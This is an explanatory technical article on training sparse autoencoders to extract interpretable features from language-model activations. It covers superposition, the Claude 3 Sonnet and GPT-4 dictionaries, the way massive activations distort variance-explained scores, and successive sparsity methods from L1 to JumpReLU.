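# Extracting millions of features from the middle layer of a large language model with sparse autoencoders

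## What a sparse autoencoder does with a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers recorded inside a language model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can contain millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as a language, a landmark or a kind of programming error. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its best-known application is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which the AI company Anthropic published in May 2024. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million directions, on activity recorded at a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized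 commercial model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of simple units called neurons, processes each token's vector separately.

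Each part applies a linear map to the vector it receives, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its values at one token and one depth are the activations that a middle-layer SAE takes as input.

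The residual stream is hard to interpret directly for two reasons. First, its individual coordinates are not special. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would give a model with identical behaviour, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 400 to mean anything. Second, the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it and reading from it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the upstream layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the downstream layers.

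### Neurons, directions and superposition

Individual neurons seem easier to interpret than coordinates of the residual stream, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which singles out its axis. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

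An alternative unit is a direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as such a direction, and an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects later support, including a direction Marks and Tegmark identified that separates true from false statements across topics and datasets. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step, while detecting one stored in some other form would take more than one.

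The linear representation hypothesis does not cover everything a model represents. Weekdays and months form circles in activation space, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models use these circles in modular arithmetic. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which concepts one looks for. Templeton and colleagues recount that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board linearly, in terms of the current player's pieces and the opponent's, but researchers at first thought the representation was non-linear because they searched for black and white pieces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. An SAE needs only a modest version, in which many of the concepts worth finding are approximately directions.

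A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then rarely occur together.

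Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five input quantities of unequal importance in two dimensions, then recover them through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When the quantities were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each quantity was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

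Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show why the ReLU matters in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, using two sparse quantities stored in one dimension. As the two become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained. They also reject the common inference that polysemantic neurons prove superposition, because perpendicular directions also produce such neurons if they lie at an angle to the neuron axes. They therefore define superposition without reference to neurons, requiring overlapping directions that a single decoder can read back to within a stated tolerance.

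Bricken and colleagues gave up on designing models without polysemantic neurons because they found that training can favour such neurons even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and decompose its activations afterwards.

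### Encoder, decoder and loss

The technique for untangling a model's activations is dictionary learning, which is older than language models. Given a large collection of vectors, it finds a list of directions such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied how the visual cortex might encode natural images using more code elements than the input has dimensions. Because such elements overlap, many different sums of them can produce the same image, and a preference for sparse codes selects only the elements that the image needs.

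Finding the weights is hard even when the directions are known, because there are more unknowns than equations and solving the sparse problem exactly is NP-hard. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before settling on the SAE, which they describe as a weak form of dictionary learning. They chose it because it can handle billions of training examples, and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it can access roughly the same information as the model.

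An SAE has two layers. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder takes an activation vector **x** of *D* dimensions and computes *F* numbers, where *F* is much larger than *D*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Each of the *F* units is a feature, which some papers call a latent. The encoder weights of feature *i* act as a template that the dot product compares with **x**. A negative bias works as a threshold, and the ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction:

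$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector **d**ᵢ is what feature *i* contributes when it is active. Scaled to length one, it is the feature direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to lower the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

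$$\mathrm{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_1 \rVert + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_F \rVert\bigr)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total amount of feature activity, and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the first. Penalising the number of active features directly would be preferable, but that number changes in whole steps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty is used as a smooth approximation.

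The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling features. Without it, halving every feature's output and doubling the length of its decoder vector would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues define the feature activation as the product *f*ᵢ(**x**)‖**d**ᵢ‖, which is how far the feature moves the reconstruction along its direction.

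### A worked example

Suppose a model's residual stream has three dimensions, and an SAE has learned five features for it, which might be labelled "tunnels", "French text", "legal text", "computer code" and "bridges". All decoder vectors have length one, the encoder templates equal the decoder vectors, every encoder bias is −0.6, and the decoder bias is zero. The word *pont* (bridge) in a French sentence produces the activation **x** = (0.6, 2.0, −0.8). By construction, this is exactly 2 times the French direction plus 1 times the bridge direction.

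| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | After the bias | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tunnels | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, French text | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3, legal text | (0, 0, 1) | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4, computer code | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.96 | −2.56 | 0 |
| 5, bridges | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The tunnel feature has a dot product of 0.6 with an activation that contains no tunnels. All of it is interference, since the tunnel and bridge directions overlap, and the bias removes it. The decoder then adds up what remains:

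$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 1.4\,(0,1,0) + 0.4\,(0.6,0,-0.8) = (0.24,\ 1.4,\ -0.32)$$

The error **x** − **x̂** is (0.36, 0.6, −0.48), and its squared length is 0.1296 + 0.36 + 0.2304 = 0.72.

Two standard measures are L0 and variance explained. L0 is the average number of features active per token, which is two for this token alone. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. If the mean over the whole corpus is zero, variance explained for this token alone is 1 − 0.72/5 = 85.6%. Both measures are calculated over a sample of tokens. If the sample also includes a token from a computer program with activation (−1.2, −1.6, 0), only feature 4 is active on that token, at 1.4, and the squared error is 0.36. Over the two tokens,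 L0 is 1.5 and variance explained is 1 − 1.08/9 = 88%.

An SAE can reconstruct an activation more closely while describing it less accurately. Setting the biases to zero makes the tunnel feature fire at 0.6, the French feature at 2.0 and the bridge feature at 1.0. The squared error on *pont* falls from 0.72 to 0.36, but the SAE's output now wrongly indicates a tunnel. With λ = 0.1, this version has a lower loss than the correct pair of features, 0.72 against 0.90. With λ = 0.5, the correct pair has the lower loss, 1.62 against 2.16. The data don't determine λ, and Templeton and colleagues admit that they had no principled way of knowing whether they had balanced reconstruction and sparsity well.

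In the example, the SAE finds the right features but underestimates both by 0.6. The L1 penalty itself causes some underestimation. For a single direction with true weight *a*, the loss (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues list this shrinkage among the limitations of their study and believe it does significant harm. Other sparsity rules avoid it.

### From one-layer models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

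The method's first strong results on language models came in autumn 2023, on small models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations recorded from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One feature fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron most closely correlated with this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its SAE contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic-script feature.

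In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had GPT-4 describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher on average than single coordinates, random directions, and the results of principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers, with independent component analysis doing about as well by layer 4 and the sparse autoencoder barely improving on the alternatives in the final layer.

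Neither result showed that the method would work on a model people actually used. Templeton and colleagues recall this as a major concern, because the engineering cost might have been prohibitive or large models might have worked differently in some basic way. Their study of Claude 3 Sonnet largely resolved the doubt. In all three of its dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes these groups as the first to apply SAEs to their own proprietary large models, with work on open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1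 following.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct matters to the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure used in earlier papers, which compares the damage with that of deleting the activations altogether. Deleting the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

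### A list of candidates

A trained SAE produces a list of candidate features, each with a direction and a measure of how active it is on any token. Its main advantage over a probe is that researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance. A probe is a classifier trained to detect one chosen property, using labelled examples of it.

The list does not show that the model uses those features, because the loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. A feature could reflect a regularity in the text that has no bearing on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it for their Arabic feature. When they subtracted the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. This kind of test has to be repeated for each feature.

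Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a direction for each point in the space, but it would reveal nothing. Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs trained as usual on language models with randomised weights got aggregate scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models in several settings.

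Lamsiyah and colleagues use sentiment to distinguish three claims about a feature. It may predict whether a text is positive, let someone steer the model towards positive text, or represent the model's own evaluation of the text. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and a feature can still be useful for steering even if the explanation of how the model uses it is wrong.

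## Choosing the layer and preparing the activations

Before training an SAE, researchers decide where in the model to record activations, what text to run through it, and how to scale the resulting vectors. Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their dictionaries on activations from the same middle layer, so their study cannot show whether another layer would have worked better. They justified their choice with a calculation, a theoretical argument and a guess.

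### Why the middle of the residual stream

An SAE with 34 million features needs about a quarter as many weights on the residual stream as on an MLP layer. Its encoder and decoder each hold one weight per feature for every dimension of the input, and the residual stream is typically a quarter as wide. Some evidence suggests that using fewer weights does not hurt reconstruction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, compares dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on a four-layer model. The normalised squared error was 0.125 on MLP activations, with 70 features active per token, and 0.095 on the residual stream, with 82 active. The comparison is rough because the two errors are shares of different quantities and the model was tiny.

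The theoretical argument for using the residual stream is based on what Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. A model is trained to predict text, and its predictions change little if layer 18 computes a concept instead of layer 17, or if each computes part of it. Many features may therefore be spread across several layers. Suppose layer 10 writes half of a feature's direction into the residual stream and layer 14 writes the other half. A dictionary trained on what either layer writes would capture only part of the feature, but the residual stream after layer 14 contains the sum of both halves.

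This works only for layers before the recording point. If layer 30 of a 50-layer model adds a third part to a feature, a dictionary at layer 25 captures the feature incompletely, and Templeton and colleagues concede that such features will be impossible to interpret properly. Concepts that the model forms entirely in later layers will be missing from the dictionary. The researchers believe that cross-layer superposition is common in large models, but they do not measure how common it is or how much of it using the middle layer avoids.

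The researchers guessed that the middle layer would contain abstract features, drawing on earlier work that included Anthropic's study of an eight-layer model and a video of "rough early thoughts" about the neurons of a 40-layer one. The dictionaries did contain abstract features, as they expected. Finding out whether the middle layer has more of them than neighbouring layers would require training dictionaries at several depths.

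OpenAI chose differently. Gao and colleagues read GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through, and the much smaller GPT-2 three-quarters of the way through, at layer 8. They wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not so near that the model had specialised in predicting the next token. They also compared layers in GPT-2, and the best depth depended on the measure:

- Simple token patterns explained the features of earlier layers more successfully.
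- Later layers had features that better matched known properties of text, such as its language or topic.
- Deleting a feature in a later layer affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens.
- Reconstruction error grew with depth until the last two layers, where it fell again.

In early experiments, the last layer gave visibly worse results than layer 8. None of this shows that the exact middle is the best choice, and GPT-2 has only 12 layers, so the pattern may not hold for models the size of Sonnet.

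A third option is to read every layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for all layers of seven open models from Alibaba, which have 24 to 64 layers each. These dictionaries have at most about 128,000 features, a small fraction of the number in the largest Sonnet dictionary. With a fixed budget, covering more layers means learning fewer features per layer.

### Text, shuffling and scale

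Templeton and colleagues collected activations on text similar to parts of Sonnet's pretraining data. The data included no images, although Sonnet can process them, and none of the transcripts between a "Human" and an "Assistant" that Anthropic used to fine-tune the model. The researchers call this a superficial limitation because the features worked on both kinds of input. One feature, which fires on dialogue and on mentions of assistants in ordinary text, also fired reliably on chat prompts. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value and asked Sonnet who it was, it answered that it was a person. Still, an SAE learns a feature only if the concept appears often enough in its training data, so a dictionary trained this way may lack features for things that occur mainly in chats.

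A dictionary trained on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, may not work after developers fine-tune that model into a chat assistant. The Sonnet dictionaries don't settle this, because Templeton and colleagues trained them on the fine-tuned model. They mention that their method also works on the base model, but that doesn't show whether a finished dictionary can be moved from one model to the other. In *Qwen-Scope*, the dictionaries for six of the seven models come from base versions. Anyone who applies them to the chat versions is assuming that fine-tuning left the feature directions roughly unchanged. A basic check is to run the same text through both versions and compare the reconstruction errors.

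The next step is to shuffle the activations, because a language model produces them in document order and neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and much of their context. A batch of neighbouring tokens therefore contains less information than its size suggests. Anthropic built software to shuffle the whole collection before training on batches of a few thousand tokens. The length of each passage also matters. Gao and colleagues gave the model only 64 tokens at a time, so their dictionaries cannot contain features that depend on anything further back.

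Finally, researchers rescale the activations, because the balance between the two terms of the loss depends on the units. If every activation becomes *c* times as long, and the SAE's output grows to match, the squared error grows by *c*² but the L1 penalty only by *c*:

$$c^2\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda c \sum_i f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert = c^2\left(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c} \sum_i f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\right)$$

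Doubling the activations has the same effect as halving λ. Anthropic therefore multiplied all activations by a single constant, so that a given λ would have the same effect in models of different sizes. The constant made the average length of the activations equal to the square root of the number of dimensions. The Sonnet study used a λ of 5 and describes a slightly different scaling, in which the average *squared* length equals the number of dimensions.

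The two rules agree only if all activations have similar lengths, and in real models some tokens have much longer activations than the rest. Suppose that 99 tokens have activations of length 1 and one token has an activation of length 100. The average length is 1.99, while the square root of the average squared length is about 10. The second rule therefore makes the ordinary activations about a fifth as long as the first rule does, and the same λ penalises their features about five times as heavily.

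### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions of the residual stream. They usually occur at the first token of a text. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that activation vectors at the first position were more than ten times as long as those elsewhere, except in the earliest and last layers. Models use tokens with massive activations as attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens available to it, and when none of them is relevant, most of it can go to the attention sink.

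Because variance depends on squared distances, even rare outliers can account for nearly all of it. In the example above, suppose the 99 ordinary activations have a total variance of about 1, and 1% of tokens lie 100 units away along one direction. These tokens add 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance along that direction. The direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component (PC1), then accounts for about 99% of the total.

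*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten open models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that it ranged from 70% to 99.9%. The share is particularly high in the middle of the model. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first layer, over 90% from the fourth to the eighth, and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained versions of the same model with random weights, it never rose much above 5%.

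### What variance explained leaves out

When one direction holds most of the variance, a high figure for variance explained may only mean that the SAE has reconstructed that direction. The size of the distortion follows from Pythagoras. The part of the error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of it, so their squared lengths add up, and the same is true of the activations themselves. Let *w*₁ be PC1's share of the variance, and let *m* be the share of variance that the reconstruction misses, which is one minus variance explained. Then

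$$m_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\, m_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\, m_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error lying along it. Dropping the first term gives

$$m_{\mathrm{rest}} \approx \frac{m_{\mathrm{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w*₁ is 0.99888, so the factor 1/(1 − *w*₁) is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The SAEs missed only 0.037% of the total variance, which means that variance explained was 99.96%. Multiplying 0.037% by 890 gives 33%, the share of the variance outside PC1 that they failed to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan also measured this share directly, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for every model they checked. Five of them show how widely the factor varies:

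| Model | PC1's share of variance | 1/(1 − w₁) | Total variance missed | Variance outside PC1 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 893 | 0.037% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 31.7 | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 30.7 | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.5 | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 3.3 | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Outside PC1, the Qwen dictionaries are the least accurate in the table, even though they look 180 times as accurate as the Gemma-2-9B ones by the usual measure. They are not useless, since a reconstruction from PC1 and the next 64 principal components misses 59% of Qwen's variance outside PC1. But comparing variance explained across models, or across layers within one model, can be badly misleading unless PC1's share is also given.

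### Important features that do not recur

Massive activations also distort the choice of features to study. Researchers often rank features by importance, meaning how much worse the model's predictions become when they set a feature to zero. In seven of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found that more important features were less likely to reappear when the same dictionary was trained again from another random start.

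For most models, they trained five SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries were small, with four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The SAEs used TopK, which keeps the 64 largest feature activations on each token, with no L1 penalty. A feature counted as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in the other dictionary. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, showed the expected pattern, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurring.

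This happens because an SAE can reconstruct the same large signal in many ways. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (6, 0), with PC1 along the first axis. One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 6 reconstructs it exactly. Two tilted features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 5, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so both solutions have a loss of zero. A space with thousands of dimensions has infinitely many such solutions, and the random initialization determines which one training reaches.

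Delisle and Tan call the tilted features "tiles". Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its alive features, and at most 2.6% recurred in another run. Tiles look important because removing one breaks the cancellation. Without the first tilted feature, the reconstruction in the example becomes (3, −4), which is wrong by 4 in a direction where the original activation was zero. To test this explanation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

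The top-ranked features were also hard to describe. One language model described GPT-2's 100 most important features, and another used the descriptions to predict where each feature would fire. The predictions scored 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen features. When the two models swapped roles, the gap was much smaller, with 0.67 for the top features and 0.71 for the random ones.

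Some of the instability comes from how researchers measure importance, because setting a tile to zero on a massive activation is a drastic intervention. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active feature's value with another positive value from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. In Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did, so the gentler test does not remove the instability in every model.

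### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to discard the extreme activations before training. *Qwen-Scope* does this but doesn't state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs on its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. At an early and a middle layer, removing 0.8% of tokens cut PC1's share of the variance from over 99% to under 3%. The share of total variance that the dictionaries missed then nearly equaled the share they missed outside PC1. Dropping only the first token of each text is less reliable. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations.

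A dictionary trained on filtered data poorly reconstructs the activations of the extreme tokens that were filtered out. When Delisle and Tan trained one for GPT-2 and substituted its reconstructions on all tokens, the model's prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary dictionary. Anyone using such a dictionary has to keep the model's original activations for the extreme tokens.

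Scaling each token separately has a similar purpose. Gao and colleagues gave every activation the same length, which stops the first token from dominating. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary, the share of variance missed outside PC1 is 10.9 times the share missed overall in the original units, but 1.03 times in the rescaled ones. Rescaling makes the reported score less misleading but doesn't necessarily improve the dictionary. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, per-token scaling slightly increased the error outside PC1 for GPT-2 and raised it from 32% to 47% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

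Delisle and Tan propose a "bypass" that removes PC1 from the SAE's input. They subtract the mean from each activation, compute its component along PC1, and subtract that too. The SAE trains on what remains. They add the stored component and the mean back to the SAE's reconstruction before it returns to the language model. This last step is essential because the model depends on PC1. Fixing that component at its average value raised Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

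In the affected models, the bypass increased the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1, by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in every other model. One reason is that an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 when a token has a massive activation, which leaves almost none for the rest of the token's content. When the SAE was cut to 63 active features to offset the one extra number the bypass stores per token, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement and three other models kept 68–80%, so the extra number does not fully explain the gain. The bypass has little effect on the dictionary as a whole, where 44–68% of features recur with or without it, and it leaves PC1 itself unexplained.

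Anyone with an existing dictionary can get much of the benefit without retraining by excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4% of alive features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. The new top features are also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. They never succeeded with the original ranking, but did in 32% of cases with the corrected one. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate rose only from zero to 4%.

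A penalty on the size of feature activations addresses the cause more directly. In the two-dimensional example, the aligned feature needs a total activation of 6 and the tilted pair needs 10, so even a small penalty favours the aligned one. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 barely changed. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300, but most of them now recurred. The penalty's strength must be chosen carefully, because the same setting left almost no features active in a different GPT-2 training setup. The penalty does not correct variance explained, which still needs the factor 1/(1 − *w*₁).

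The L1 penalty that Templeton and colleagues used is of this kind. Delisle and Tan compared sparsity rules on eight models and found that, across those models, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared 95–100% of their top 50 features between runs. This suggests that importance rankings from the Sonnet dictionaries are safer to rely on than those from TopK dictionaries, although the test used far smaller dictionaries and models.

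The Sonnet dictionaries' modest score also limits how large PC1's share of the variance, *w*₁, could have been. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, and does no worse than guessing the mean elsewhere, explains at least *w*₁ of the variance. The dictionaries in the Sonnet study explained at least 65%, so if the weakest was close to that figure, PC1 cannot have held much more than 65% of the variance used for scoring. A smaller share would still matter. If PC1 held half the variance and the SAE captured all of it, a total of 65% would mean that the SAE explained only 30% of the rest.

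## Training one dictionary and keeping its features alive

Templeton and colleagues trained the Sonnet dictionaries with a recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024. It produced usable features, but about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired. Most later changes to the recipe address either these unused features or the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

### The April 2024 recipe

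Training starts with decoder vectors that point in random directions and have the same length. Anthropic suggests a length of about 0.1 but says it had no principled way of choosing it. Each feature's encoder weights start as a copy of its decoder vector, so the feature initially responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. All biases start at zero.

At each step, the SAE processes a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 activations. The Adam optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. If the gradient is longer than 1, the training code shortens it to 1, which limits the damage one unusual batch can do. By default, the learning rate is 0.00005 and training runs for 200,000 steps, which covers about 820 million activations at the larger batch size.

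The penalty coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value of 5 over the first 5% of the steps. An untrained feature points in a random direction and contributes little to the reconstruction, so a full penalty from the start could push its activations to zero before it became useful. The learning rate stays constant for the first 80% of the run, then falls steadily to zero so that the weights can settle.

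Training runs for a fixed number of steps. For the 34-million-feature dictionary, Templeton and colleagues chose that number using scaling laws, which predict the best use of a computing budget. They used each activation only once, tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the run with the lowest loss. A final rescaling gives every decoder vector length one without changing any output.

Raising λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstructions less accurate. In Anthropic's tests on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 reduced L0 from 82 to 33 to 9 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. A fair comparison between sparsity rules therefore has to hold L0 fixed and compare the errors, or hold the error fixed and compare L0.

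### From L1 to JumpReLU

The L1 penalty depends on the size of feature activations, so it shrinks even the correct ones. Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage by fixing which features were active on each token and then finding the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU dictionaries, these values were higher on average than the encoder's. TopK dictionaries showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of dictionary, so shrinkage was not the only problem with L1.

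A ReLU encoder selects which features are active and estimates their strength in a single step. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. In a Gated SAE, the L1 penalty applies only to the selection, so it no longer shrinks the strength estimates. The selection is binary and passes back no useful gradient, so the training loss includes an extra term to train it. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

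TopK has no penalty, so its loss is the squared error. On each token it keeps only the *k* largest pre-activations, which are the encoder's outputs before any sparsity rule. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size. With 32,768 features it was about as good as Gated. But features outside the top *k* get no gradient, and every token has to use the same number of features, regardless of how much it contains.

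*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaced TopK's limit of *k* active features per token with a limit for the whole batch. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest pre-activations, so some tokens can have more than *k* active features and others fewer. In one dictionary, the number per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, the SAE uses a fixed threshold instead, so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. This threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK at the same average L0. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) used BatchTopK for every SAE in its study.

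JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty of λ for each active feature, which L1 only approximates. The thresholds are difficult to train because usually no pre-activation in the batch lies exactly at θ, so moving θ slightly changes nothing and the gradient with respect to it is zero.

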